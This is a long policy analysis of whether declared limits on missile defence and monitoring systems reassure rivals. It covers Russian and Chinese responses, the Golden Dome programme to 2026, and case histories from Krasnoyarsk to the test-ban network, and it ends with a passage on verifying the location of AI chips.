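The American system of 2018 was a weak reason to build even the long-range weapons. In the earlier worked example, Russia could expect about 390 of its 400 surviving warheads to get past 44 interceptors. It also had cheaper remedies. Sankaran mentions disguising warheads as decoys, and exploding a nuclear weapon in space before an attack to blind the defenders' radars. Neither would have put the United States in any new danger. A Russian planner would need something as exotic as Poseidon only if he expected a far larger defence or very few surviving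 warheads.

The second expectation also involves accurate conventional weapons. Russian officials have long feared that American cruise missiles could destroy part of their nuclear force without a nuclear strike, leaving interceptors to stop the missiles that Russia could still launch. If that fear motivated Russia's new weapons, missile defence matters mainly in combination with cruise missiles, and removing it would remove only part of the motive. Status probably mattered as well. Putin showed the weapons in animated films less than three weeks before a presidential election, and he complained that nobody had listened to Russia before.

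Design bureaus also had an interest in keeping old projects alive. Avangard grew out of Soviet work in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union sought a response to Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against all missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in December 1985 that he did not think the president personally meant to use the shield against the Soviet Union, but that he had to judge it "not in accordance with intentions, but in accordance with the potential capabilities". Missile defence therefore helped to start the project, but Reagan never claimed that this defence was limited, and the project continued for decades after the initiative ended.

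### China's silos and warheads

In 2001, when Feith made his forecast, China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, and for most of the next two decades it added to them slowly. It then expanded its arsenal faster, from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, by the Pentagon's estimates. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found three new missile fields with about 300 silos in total.

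The timing of China's silo construction does not closely match the growth of the American defence. The number of interceptors in Alaska and California reached 44 in 2017 and stayed there. Work on the first Chinese silo field seems to have begun in early 2020, some months before an SM-3 interceptor hit an ICBM-class target. Chinese planners could still have been looking ahead, since the Pentagon was already writing in 2019 about using SM-3 ships to protect the American homeland. But several other things had also changed by 2020. Relations over Taiwan had worsened, and the United States had left the treaty that banned its land-based intermediate-range missiles. Xi Jinping had set the goal of a world-class military by mid-century. China's missile troops had become a separate service at the end of 2015, which gave them more influence in arguments over money.

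The type of weapon helps to distinguish these causes. Silos help against interceptors only by adding to the number of missiles. A large field of silos is good at absorbing an attack, because the attacker must aim at every silo, including any that are empty. The fields therefore point to fear of a first strike, perhaps with conventional weapons, or to a wish for a larger force in general.

The fractional orbital bombardment system that China tested in 2021 looks much more like a response to missile defence. The weapon enters a low orbit and comes down before completing a circuit, so it can approach the United States from the south, away from most of the radars and interceptors. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China, which Sankaran quotes, attributed the system "in part" to "long-term concerns about United States missile defense capabilities". American officials gain nothing by saying that their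 own defence provoked a Chinese weapon, so their statement is better evidence than a Chinese complaint would be.

### Why Chinese experts doubt the assurances

The fullest account of Chinese thinking is Zhao's *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). He finds that officers, civilian experts and senior leaders in China sincerely suspect that the United States has an unannounced plan to eventually be able to intercept every missile China could fire after an American first strike.

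Chinese suspicion comes partly from inconsistencies that Chinese analysts see in American policy. In one real inconsistency, Congress removed the word "limited" from the law on homeland missile defence in December 2016, then three years later wrote into law the distinction between rogue states and near-peers.

China cannot tell whether the United States has left its deterrent alone by choice or because a larger defence was too expensive and did not work. Only restraint by choice would last if the technology became cheaper and better. Zhao also points out that American officials have never explained how China should distinguish a defence against North Korean missiles from one that could stop Chinese missiles. Without such an explanation, Chinese experts see new radars and interceptors in Japan, South Korea and Guam, and continuing research on interceptors in space, as the visible part of a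 larger defence.

Zhao is equally critical of his Chinese colleagues. Officials in Beijing generally do not say whether they worry most about their long-range nuclear missiles, their regional ones or their conventional ones. Some analysts make technically unsound claims. China has had little serious internal discussion of how large a force would be enough, and prominent experts recommend developing countermeasures of every kind, from penetrating missiles to cyber attacks on the defence's communications. Because concern about missile defence is so widespread, people who want such programmes have little trouble persuading the government to support them.

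This makes it hard to say whether American defences are a cause of the build-up or a pretext for it, and they could be both. Leaders who really fear those defences are less likely to resist weapons that a commander or a manufacturer wants for other reasons, and the resulting force reflects all of these motives. Zhao himself concludes that it is unclear how much missile defence contributes to China's anxiety compared with other causes.

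He recommends that Washington look for clearer technical lines between the two kinds of defence, discuss a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and help Chinese experts understand the American domestic debate. The last proposal might backfire, because Chinese experts who followed that debate closely would find both officials who sincerely want only to stop North Korea and people like Soofer and Ellis, who think the exemption for China is a mistake and who might be in office next.

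### Technological creep

Sankaran offers an explanation that requires no hidden plan. He uses "technological creep" to describe how engineers and programme managers improve a weapon step by step, for their own professional reasons, until it can do something important that no senior official has examined for its effect on stability. A foreign threat then serves to justify the spending.

His model case is the accuracy of American ICBMs. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT spent decades refining inertial navigation, which guides a vehicle by measuring its acceleration. Draper and his colleagues would have been as happy improving the navigation of airliners, but the Air Force was willing to pay because it wanted to hit Soviet missiles in their silos. Together, many small gains produced a force that gave Soviet leaders reason to fear a first strike.

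Sankaran sees the same process in missile defence. Each interceptor in Alaska and California carries one kill vehicle, the part that collides with the warhead. Between 2004 and 2009, the Missile Defense Agency spent $700 million on work to fit several on one interceptor. Robert Gates, the secretary of defence, cancelled the work because he thought it suited a threat from Russia or China and went beyond what was needed against Iran or North Korea. The Pentagon revived it in 2015 and expects to use it in the next generation of interceptors. If 44 interceptors carried four kill vehicles each instead of one, the defence could aim four kill vehicles at each of 44 warheads rather than 11.

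The other improvements were incremental. Ships became able to fire using data from distant sensors, which the agency's director said increased the area they could defend sevenfold. In the 2019 review, the Pentagon suggested positioning such ships to protect the homeland in a crisis. After the successful 2020 test, the deputy secretary of defence reportedly approved moving 11 SM-3 IIA interceptors from research to deployment. Sankaran's purchase figures imply a stock of roughly 100 by 2029, about half the 200 extra interceptors in the earlier worked example. The Navy would need many of those 100 for its regional missions.

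Congress ordered the 2020 test, and a defence secretary stopped the multiple kill vehicle before his successors restarted it. Senior people made these decisions, so "creep" is not quite the right word. The case for the multiple kill vehicle had also changed by 2015, since North Korea had been improving its missiles and several kill vehicles are a reasonable answer to decoys. Sankaran's argument is strongest on the narrower point that the people who approved each step did not have to consider how all the steps together would look from Moscow or Beijing. The agency had unusual freedom to change its plans without higher approval, and when a deputy secretary of defence tried to increase oversight in 2020, Congress stopped him.

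If he is right, an official can honestly describe a system's purpose and still mislead a rival about what it will be able to do, because the official does not know either. More sincere statements would not help, but requiring a review of how each new capability would affect Russia and China might.

### How Washington read China's interceptors

China has been testing its own interceptors. In January 2010 it announced that it had intercepted a missile in midcourse, and it described the test as defensive and not aimed at any country. This description put almost no limit on the system's purpose, since it did not name a threat.

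American officials did not take such descriptions at face value. When China announced another anti-missile test in July 2014, the State Department called it an anti-satellite test. Washington judged the Chinese interceptor by what it could hit, much as Beijing judges American ones. The two kinds of test are hard to tell apart because an interceptor that can hit a warhead coasting through space can also hit a satellite in low orbit, whose path is easier to predict. The United States demonstrated this in 2008 when it shot down a failing satellite with a modified SM-3, a year after China destroyed one of its own satellites.

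The United States did not add warheads in response to a few test interceptors, but it did not need to, because they could not threaten its force of well over a thousand deployed warheads. Sankaran finds it "implausible" that the United States would accept a Russian or Chinese programme on the scale of its own. The American reaction to the Tallinn sites in the 1960s suggests that he is right.

### Before and after January 2025

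President Trump's order of January 2025 ended the assurances, which allows a rough test of whether they had reassured Moscow and Beijing. If they had, Russian and Chinese responses should have changed clearly afterwards.

Russia and China responded to the US "Golden Dome" missile defence plans on 8 May 2025 with a joint statement on global strategic stability. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, reports that they called the plans "deeply destabilizing" and accused Washington of deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability. They added that this put "hardly surmountable obstacles" in the way of nuclear arms control.

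A year later Putin visited Beijing and the two governments issued a much broader document. Xinhua published the official text as *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2026). Its declared subject is their whole relationship, so a shorter or longer passage on missile defence than the year before would mean little. According to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026), the two governments called the planned Golden Dome shield a threat to strategic stability and criticised Washington for not trying to replace New START.

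The table sets these statements beside earlier ones quoted by Sankaran.

| Year | American position | Russian and Chinese statements that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Defences will not alter the nuclear balance with Russia or China (2010 reviews) | Medvedev: a "new arms race" without an agreement |
| 2019 | The United States relies on deterrence against large Russian and Chinese attacks | Joint call to end "unrestricted development" of a global defence |
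| 2022 | The same, while staying ahead of North Korea | Joint claim that the defence is meant to support "disarming strikes" |
| 2025 | A shield against peers, near-peers and rogues | Joint claim that Washington deliberately seeks a first-strike capability |
| 2026 | First stage gives priority to decapitation and rogue attacks (September) | Joint claim that Golden Dome threatens strategic stability (May) |

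The 2025 accusation was longer and named a specific programme, but it was in substance the one Russia and China had made in February 2022. They said then that the defence was meant to help the United States disarm them, even though US policy at the time exempted them. This is what one would expect if they had never believed the exemption. But they may have been more alarmed in 2025 and could hardly show it in their statements, because they had already made the worst accusation available.

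What Russia and China say about missile defence also depends on the occasion. Six months after the May statement, Xi and Putin joined Trump in the Shenzhen declaration, which covered UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) shows that the declaration mentioned strategic stability only in its opening paragraph and did not mention missile defence. Trump was unlikely to sign a text that criticised his own programme. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they announced no arms-control talks, and that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

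Changes in Russian and Chinese forces would be better evidence, but less than two years is too short for them to show a response. China paraded new long-range missiles in September 2025, and Russia announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon that October. Putin had presented both Russian weapons in 2018, and a new ICBM usually takes many years to develop, so none of these programmes can have begun as a reply to the order. At most, the order affected the pace of the programmes or when the two governments chose to show the weapons.

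Russia's behaviour over New START suggests that it is calm about Golden Dome in the short run. The treaty lapsed in February 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US, but fail to clinch*, Moscow had proposed keeping its limits on missiles and warheads for another year, and Trump did not respond. A government that expected Golden Dome to cancel its deterrent soon would be unlikely to offer to cap its own warheads, even for a year. Putin may have expected a refusal, but he risked Trump accepting. OSW, a Polish research institute, reports that China supported the same ceilings, but this is weaker evidence because they would not have applied to China.

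The end of the treaty also makes the comparison unreliable from now on. If Russia puts more warheads on its missiles in 2027, it may be responding to Golden Dome, the loss of the treaty's limits, or growth in the Chinese or American arsenal. Missiles with a shorter boost phase, or weapons for destroying satellites in low orbit, would be easier to interpret, because they would suggest a response to interceptors in space.

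### Golden Dome at the end of 2026 and the case for it

By then the programme was well short of the shield that Trump had ordered. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* describes the first stage as much smaller than the system in the order. The Arms Control Association reports that General Guetlein put his programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty for a system that would fully carry out the order. Guetlein's plan would cost about a third as much per year.

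Golden Dome's funding was also uncertain. The Pentagon had asked for $17.5 billion for 2027 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a budget bill on its own, and only about $400 million through the ordinary budget (Military Times, *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*, 2026). In November, Senate appropriators cut the request sharply in a draft bill, and the Republican-led committee warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director said the same week that work was continuing with money from 2026 (Minadeo, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

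The orbital interceptors, which would worry rivals most, were still at the prototype stage. Twelve companies had received contracts in April. By early December the Pentagon had dropped several, including SpaceX and Booz Allen Hamilton, from parts of the competition, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. Guetlein has said he would abandon the interceptors if they cost too much. The Democrats, many of them sceptical, take control of Congress in January 2027.

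Defenders of Golden Dome have a serious reply to the charge that it is destabilising. China roughly tripled its warheads, and Russia announced its new weapons, while the United States was still promising not to defend against either country's arsenal. Both accused Washington of planning to disarm them anyway. If the promise produced neither restraint nor trust, the United States gave up little by dropping it, and it may gain a defence against small strikes meant to deter it from helping an ally. Some American politicians similarly argue that keeping New START's limits would have made it harder to respond to China's build-up.

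The record supports the first half of this reply, that the exemption earned little trust, but it does not show that a real limit would also have failed. While officials were giving the assurances, the interceptors became more capable, the ships more numerous and the radars far more sensitive, and Washington refused to accept treaty limits on any of them. Russia and China may have been reacting to the hardware all along. If so, the period from 2002 to 2025 provides much better evidence of how they respond to promises of restraint than of how they would respond to actual restraint.

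Rivals cannot see the budget details they would need to judge whether the present plan is as modest as its defenders may claim. The Pentagon has refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office on the design, and a spokesperson for the programme cited operational security when declining to give details. The parts that officials do describe are meant to be flexible. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the Army's space and missile defence forces, told reporters in October that commanders would be able to use "any sensor, best shooter" across the country. This kind of network makes sense for a defender with few interceptors, but it also means that each new radar or interceptor adds to the whole defence, whichever threat the Pentagon bought it to meet.

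## Case histories of monitoring with a declared purpose

A sensor that a government buys to watch one country can usually watch others, and a tool for tracking AI chips may raise the same problem. Six older monitoring systems are documented well enough to compare on four points: their declared purpose, what else they could do, who controlled the data, and what happened.

### A Soviet radar in the wrong place

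In July 1983 American analysts identified a half-built radar in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. In a report, the CIA compared its construction schedule and the tilt of its antenna with those of similar Soviet radars, and judged that it was meant to give early warning of a missile attack. Soviet officials said the radar would track objects in space.

The wording of the ABM Treaty gave the Soviet Union a reason to say that its Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites. Article VI(b), as quoted in a U.S. State Department paper, allowed new radars "for early warning" only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles but is badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. The article did not mention radars for tracking satellites. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 465 miles (about 750 km) from the nearest border and faced across 2,500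 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

American officials disagreed about what the Siberian radar was for. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that the Pentagon stressed its possible use in a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials thought it could provide early warning. A CIA study of June 1986 concluded that the radar would close the last gap in Soviet warning coverage, and that the builders had chosen the site to save money and to be near transport. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, considers that study accurate. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, likewise describes the radar as part of an early-warning plan that the Soviet government approved in September 1979. He adds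 that the early-warning radars were also meant to track satellites, so the official explanation was a half-truth.

The radar's real purpose was less threatening than the Pentagon suspected, but Moscow could not disclose it without admitting that the radar broke the treaty. Some Soviet officials understood that it did. In a note of December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, Vitaly Katayev of the Central Committee staff wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought members of Congress to the site, where the party took more than 1,000 photographs. Secretary of State George Shultz later said the visit had only confirmed what Washington already knew.

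Soviet officials then looked for a way to keep the building or to get something for it. In November 1987, several of the most senior officials proposed trading the radar against American radars in Greenland and England. Their memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, also suggested dismantling the radar's equipment, as a last resort, if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

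At a treaty review in August 1988, the Soviet arms control official Viktor Karpov offered to restrict the radar to space tracking, for instance with baffles to limit the angle of its beam, and to let Americans inspect it. A few days later he suggested that the two countries run the station together. The United States refused both ideas because they would not restore what an American official called "lead time protection", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Large radars are slow to build, so keeping them out of the interior gave each country years of warning before the other could have a nationwide defence. A finished radar would remove that warning even if its operators used it only to track satellites.

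That autumn the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research. Shultz replied that the offer was acceptable only if no part of the large radar remained, since the Soviets could easily convert it back. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* also records a remark by Colin Powell, the national security adviser, about a smaller dispute over radar parts at Gomel: "The question was not the purpose of the radar, but its location."

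The Americans were less open about their own radars. When Shevardnadze asked to visit the one in Greenland, Shultz answered that the treaty allowed the United States to modernise it and that "what you see is not as important as what we say".

In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" and that Moscow would dismantle it. He said it had taken the leadership some time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum.

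The radar did Moscow far more harm than good. A second U.S. State Department *Editorial Note* shows that by November 1988 Washington was refusing to conclude any further strategic arms agreement until the Soviets corrected the violation. Podvig thinks the gap in warning coverage was not a serious problem, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were submarine-launched ones unsuited to a disarming strike.

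### The THAAD radar in South Korea

In July 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy one battery of THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system that intercepts short- to intermediate-range missiles near the end of their flight. US Forces Korea said the system would be "focused solely on North Korea", according to The Diplomat's *It's Official the United States and South Korea Agree to Deploy THAAD* (2016).

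Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US, South Korea Agree to Deploy THAAD* reports that Frank Rose, an American arms control official, had argued that THAAD's interceptors could not hit Chinese missiles on their way to the United States. But China objected mainly to the radar. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the radar's capability "goes far beyond the defense need of the Korean peninsula". Rose answered that the radar would not improve American capabilities in the region, but Beijing had no obvious way to check this.

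The radar has two modes. In forward-based mode, it looks for missiles soon after launch, while their engines are still burning. In terminal mode, it tracks incoming missiles for the battery's own interceptors. U.S. Forces Korea's *THAAD Fact Sheet* says the radar has different roles with THAAD than on its own. The claim of a limited purpose therefore depended partly on how the operators used the radar, which a photograph of the site would not reveal.

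ISDP's *THAAD on the Korean Peninsula* gives the interceptors a range of 200 km and the radar a range of up to 1,000 km. At 1,000 km, the curve of the Earth hides everything below roughly 60 km, so the radar could track Chinese missiles in flight but not launchers moving on the ground. Tracking those flights might help the United States learn to tell Chinese warheads from decoys. If the 1,000 km figure is right, the silo fields in northern and western China are well out of range. China's concern was reasonable for missiles that pass near Korea, but weak for much of the force that could reach the United States.

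China punished South Korea for hosting the THAAD battery, although the United States owned it. CSIS's *China & South Korea End THAAD Dispute* lists retail, tourism, cosmetics and entertainment among the targeted industries, and Kim and Blanchard (2017), in *China, South Korea agree to mend ties after THAAD standoff*, call the effect on businesses that relied on Chinese customers devastating. The pressure did not stop the deployment. The American military declared the system operational in early May 2017, with two of its six launchers. President Moon Jae-in, elected days later, at first held back the other four but then changed his mind, according to the Arms Control Association's *Moon Reverses THAAD Decision*.

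On 31 October 2017 China and South Korea agreed to restore normal relations, and South Korea kept the THAAD battery. According to National Review, its foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, indicated that South Korea would not add to its existing THAAD system, join an American regional missile defence, or enter a military alliance with the United States and Japan. Defense Daily's *Foreign Minister South Korea Not Considering Additional THAADs* also quotes her as saying that THAAD had "nothing to do with" American missile defence and that Seoul had nothing to apologise for.

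These limits restricted how far the defence could grow and whether it could join a larger network, and did not mention North Korea. They therefore addressed Chinese fears more directly than the original assurance had. Seoul also gave up little by accepting them. The South China Morning Post reports that it had long resisted joining an integrated American system because it wanted autonomy and disliked working with Japan. It is hard to tell how much the limits mattered to Beijing. China may have settled mainly because the boycott had not worked, or because it wanted good relations with Moon.

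The settlement soon proved fragile. In 2020 Nam Gwan-pyo, a presidential security official at the time of the dispute, said that the three limits had been neither a promise nor an agreement. Jeong's *China Responds to THAAD 'Three No's Agreement' Denial* reports that a Chinese spokesman insisted there had been an agreement. In July 2022, under a new South Korean government, Beijing again demanded that Seoul keep the previous government's promise not to deploy more THAAD, according to Korea Pro's *Mad about THAAD* (2022). Because the two governments disagreed about whether they had agreed to the limits, the limits were not much firmer than a scope statement.

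### The radars at Vardø

Russian suspicion of the radar site at Vardø, a Norwegian fishing port about 50 km from Russia, predates the radars now in dispute. In August 1988, during the argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet delegates complained about a new radar at Vardø, saying its signals resembled those of American missile-defence radars being tested in the Pacific.

In June 1997 Norway accepted an offer to host Globus II, an American radar that had stood at an air force base in California. The Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *The Globus II Radar and Norwegian Surveillance Activities in the North* (2000) lists the radar's tasks as tracking satellites, conducting research, and gathering intelligence on Norway's surroundings. The minister, Eldbjørg Løwer, wrote that Norway had to watch the area because there were Russian nuclear weapons close to the border. She also wrote that the radar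 would not be part of any American missile defence and was technically unsuited to it.

The last point was open to doubt. In *New radar in Vardo makes Norway bomb target*, Sellevåg (1998) quoted an American programme text that said the radar would keep its "inherent potential to support other missions". Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, later argued that no other radar had both the range and the resolution to tell a warhead from a decoy on a flight from Iran to the eastern or central United States (Federation of American Scientists, *A GLOBUS II / HAVE STARE Sourcebook*, 2013).

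Postol and the ministry may each be partly right. Globus II has a single narrow beam, which its operators aim by turning a 27-metre dish, so it would be nearly useless against hundreds of Russian warheads but might help against one or two Iranian ones. In that case it would serve the declared purpose of American missile defence while posing little threat to Russia's deterrent.

The United States owns the radar and Norwegians operate it. Norway's parliamentary committee on the secret services inspected the station in 2002 and 2006 with an outside technical expert, and found no breach of the rule that all activities there must be under national control. American requests went to a Norwegian operator, who had to start each task by hand. The committee said remote control was impossible "with today's configuration".

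This arrangement separates the two missions fairly well, because missile defence needs data immediately and satellite cataloguing does not. But Norway and the United States could change it, and Russia cannot verify it. A ban on sharing data in real time also does not cover recordings. If the radar also measures Russian missile tests, American engineers could use the results years later to help a missile defence system recognise Russian warheads. Norway keeps the radar's intelligence work secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happens.

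Norway's assurances have had little visible effect on Moscow. On 24 March 2017 nine Russian aircraft flew a mock attack on Vardø, according to The Barents Observer's *US and Norway upgrade eye on border to northern Russia* (2018). By then Norway was building a newer radar there, Globus III, which its intelligence service said would not be connected to any country's missile defence. In May 2019 the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said there was "every reason to believe" the radar would watch Russian territory and join the American missile defence. She also warned of countermeasures, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Retaliate if US Deploys Radar Facility in Norway's Vardo* (2019). Domani's *Tra pescatori, informatori e radar Nato* still describes Vardø as the first place the Kremlin would attack in a war.

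Norway had already admitted the first half of Zakharova's charge. Russian ballistic-missile submarines have a home port 148 km from Vardø, and a station that collects intelligence on their surroundings would worry Moscow even if it had no connection with missile defence. Norway's statements about interceptors therefore might not reassure Russia, even if they were entirely true.

### UN inspectors in Iraq

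After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Most of the inspectors worked for a body called UNSCOM. Iraq hid weapons and documents, so the inspectors needed intelligence from governments, and UN resolutions called on governments to provide it.

The United States collected intelligence through UNSCOM in two ways, only one of which had UNSCOM's consent. In the first, inspectors secretly installed equipment that picked up the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces. A January 1999 Washington Post article, reposted by Klevnas, says this went on intermittently for nearly three years. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts relevant to disarmament and kept other material for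 itself. American officials blamed Iraq for this because the same organisations guarded both the weapons and the regime.

In the second operation, technicians installing equipment for UNSCOM hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. Gellman (1999) reported that American agencies did this for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* stresses that the information was unrelated to UNSCOM's task.

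The secret antennas were plainly an abuse, but the radio intercepts are harder to judge. The people hiding Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam, so inspectors looking for the weapons had to listen to them. Coe and Vaynman model this problem, in which the information that proves compliance also helps an enemy attack. Even if a stricter mandate had forbidden the United States to keep the extra material, Americans would still have heard it.

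Butler told a newspaper that the inspectors were "absolutely not" spies, while Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, believed the evidence that they had helped the United States to undermine the Iraqi government. The Institute for Public Accuracy collected press reports of both views. The two views are easier to reconcile if Butler knew only what his own staff had approved.

In December 1998 President Clinton ordered four days of bombing because Iraq was not cooperating with weapons inspectors. Inspectors did not return until 2002, under a new organisation. Scott Ritter, a former lead inspector, said in an interview for PBS Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that CIA infiltration undermined the mission, though he also blamed weak support from Washington and the Security Council. The disclosures about the infiltration gave Iraq a well-founded reason to resist any return, but they did not cause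 the breakdown of inspections. Newspapers published most of the details after the bombing, and Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years before it.

### Tracing terrorist finance through SWIFT

SWIFT is a consortium that carries the messages banks use to arrange international transfers. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly began to search its records for payments connected with terrorism. When the press revealed the programme in 2006, European officials were angry. The records could serve many purposes besides counter-terrorism, since they also show which companies trade with each other and how individuals spend their money.

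Europe gained a say in the programme when SWIFT reorganised its computer systems and much of the data remained on servers in the EU. According to the European Commission (2010), this is why the Treasury needed an agreement. The European Parliament rejected an interim deal because it lacked safeguards, and the two sides negotiated a stricter one.

The agreement's declared purpose is to prevent and prosecute terrorism, but most of its text covers how the Treasury may obtain and use the records. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 July 2010 on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010) contains articles on requests, safeguards, deletion and the transfer of data to others. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether each American request meets the terms. The Associated Press (2010) reported that an EU official would be present when American officials received the data.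 The agreement ran for five years and now renews each year unless one party objects, according to EU Monitor. The EU can therefore end it without proving a violation.

European and American officials review the programme together. According to Parltrack, the Commission was satisfied after the fifth review, which covered 2016 to 2018, that the safeguards worked and that Europol was doing its job. The review is useful evidence, but it is not independent, because European police also receive leads from the programme and the Commission wanted it to continue. The safeguards cover only data obtained through the programme. In October 2013, after reports that the US National Security Agency had accessed SWIFT's data by other means, the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission kept it.

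SWIFT later excluded named Iranian and Russian banks from its service, but this did not depend on the Treasury's access to anyone's messages.

### A network that shares its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set up a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. Its stations measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and airborne radioactivity. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes it on to member states. The centre receives and sends a total of more than 30 gigabytes a day on average, according to *International Data Centre*, published by the CTBTO, which runs the network.

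The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* requires the centre to process the measurements for all parties, free of charge. No single state can keep the useful part of the data to itself, as the United States did in Iraq. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test, so the centre does not accuse anyone. States with skilled analysts still learn more from the same data, so in 2022 the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* began offering training and equipment to other states.

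The CTBTO's data have uses beyond the declared one, such as tsunami warnings and whale research, and the organisation advertises these uses to attract governments that care little about nuclear tests. Its rules are stricter for scientists than for states. Researchers may use the data only for the purpose in their contract and may not pass the data on.

Governments found this network easier to accept partly because it reveals so little. A seismic station can detect an underground explosion but cannot locate a missile launcher. Even so, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data in August 2019, within days of a fatal explosion at a missile test site. The treaty has never entered into force, so member states have accepted the stations without having to admit inspectors to a suspected test site.

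### What went with acceptance

| System | Declared purpose | Other possible use | Control of the data | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Tracking satellites | Early warning, guiding a missile defence | Soviet Union | US refused further arms agreements; USSR dismantled it |
| THAAD radar | North Korean missiles | Watching Chinese missiles in flight | United States | Boycott, then a disputed settlement |
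| Vardø radars | Satellites, research, Norwegian intelligence | Telling warheads from decoys | Norway, with data to the US | Russian threats and a mock attack |
| UN inspectors in Iraq | Finding banned weapons | Spying on the regime | UNSCOM formally, the US in part | Inspections ended; disclosures discredited them |
| SWIFT tracking | Terrorist finance | Commercial and private information | US Treasury, with European checks since 2010 | The EU accepted it under stricter rules |
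| Nuclear-test network | Detecting nuclear tests | Science, disaster warning | Shared among member states | Wide participation, with some lapses |

The two systems that won broad acceptance either sent their data to the governments concerned or let those governments check requests for it. Norway's oversight of Vardø was probably genuine, but Russia had no part in it. In Iraq the United Nations had authority over the inspections, but Americans handled some of the equipment, and their involvement mattered more than the UN mandate. Whether the owner told the truth does not explain these outcomes well. The United States rejected a misleading Soviet account of Krasnoyarsk, but Russia also rejected a Norwegian account of Vardø that two parliamentary inspections had largely supported.

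Five of these cases were chosen because they caused well-documented disputes, and the nuclear-test network was included as a contrast. Monitoring systems that caused no dispute leave fewer records, so the table cannot show how often a declared purpose fails to reassure. The cases also differ in more than who controls the data. The EU and the United States are allies, while Russia and Norway are on opposite sides of a military frontier. An ally of Norway might have tolerated the Vardø radars under the same rules, and a rival of the United States might have rejected the SWIFT agreement.

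Comparing stages of a single case removes some of these differences. In 2010 the SWIFT programme kept the same purpose and the same two parties, but the European Parliament accepted it only after the rules on access had changed. Moscow went further at Krasnoyarsk, offering to let Americans inspect the radar and help run it, but Washington still refused. The EU worried about what the Treasury might do with information, so controlling access addressed its concern. Washington worried that Moscow could later build a defence around the finished radar, and sharing its data would not have slowed that work.

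## Technical evidence on AI misuse monitoring

AI monitoring can worry a major developer for the same reasons that SWIFT worried the EU and the Krasnoyarsk radar worried the United States. A tool that locates chips also shows how many a company has at each site, and a later software update might let someone switch the chips off.

Governments and companies have four main tools: location checks on chips, identity checks on cloud customers, measurement of large training runs, and AI companies' own searches for harmful use.

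### How a timed reply limits distance

Developers train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, most of them Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs). American export rules bar the best chips from China, but smugglers have moved large numbers there through third countries. Location verification is a technical check on where a chip is operating.

To check where a chip is, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends it a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key its manufacturer stored in it, and the signature shows which chip answered. The landmark measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip took 10 ms, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km and the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms cannot be in southern China, nearly 2,000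 km away.

A long delay proves much less about where a chip is, because messages take indirect routes and are held up in equipment along the way. The check can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a failed check gives officials a reason to investigate, not proof that anyone moved the chip.

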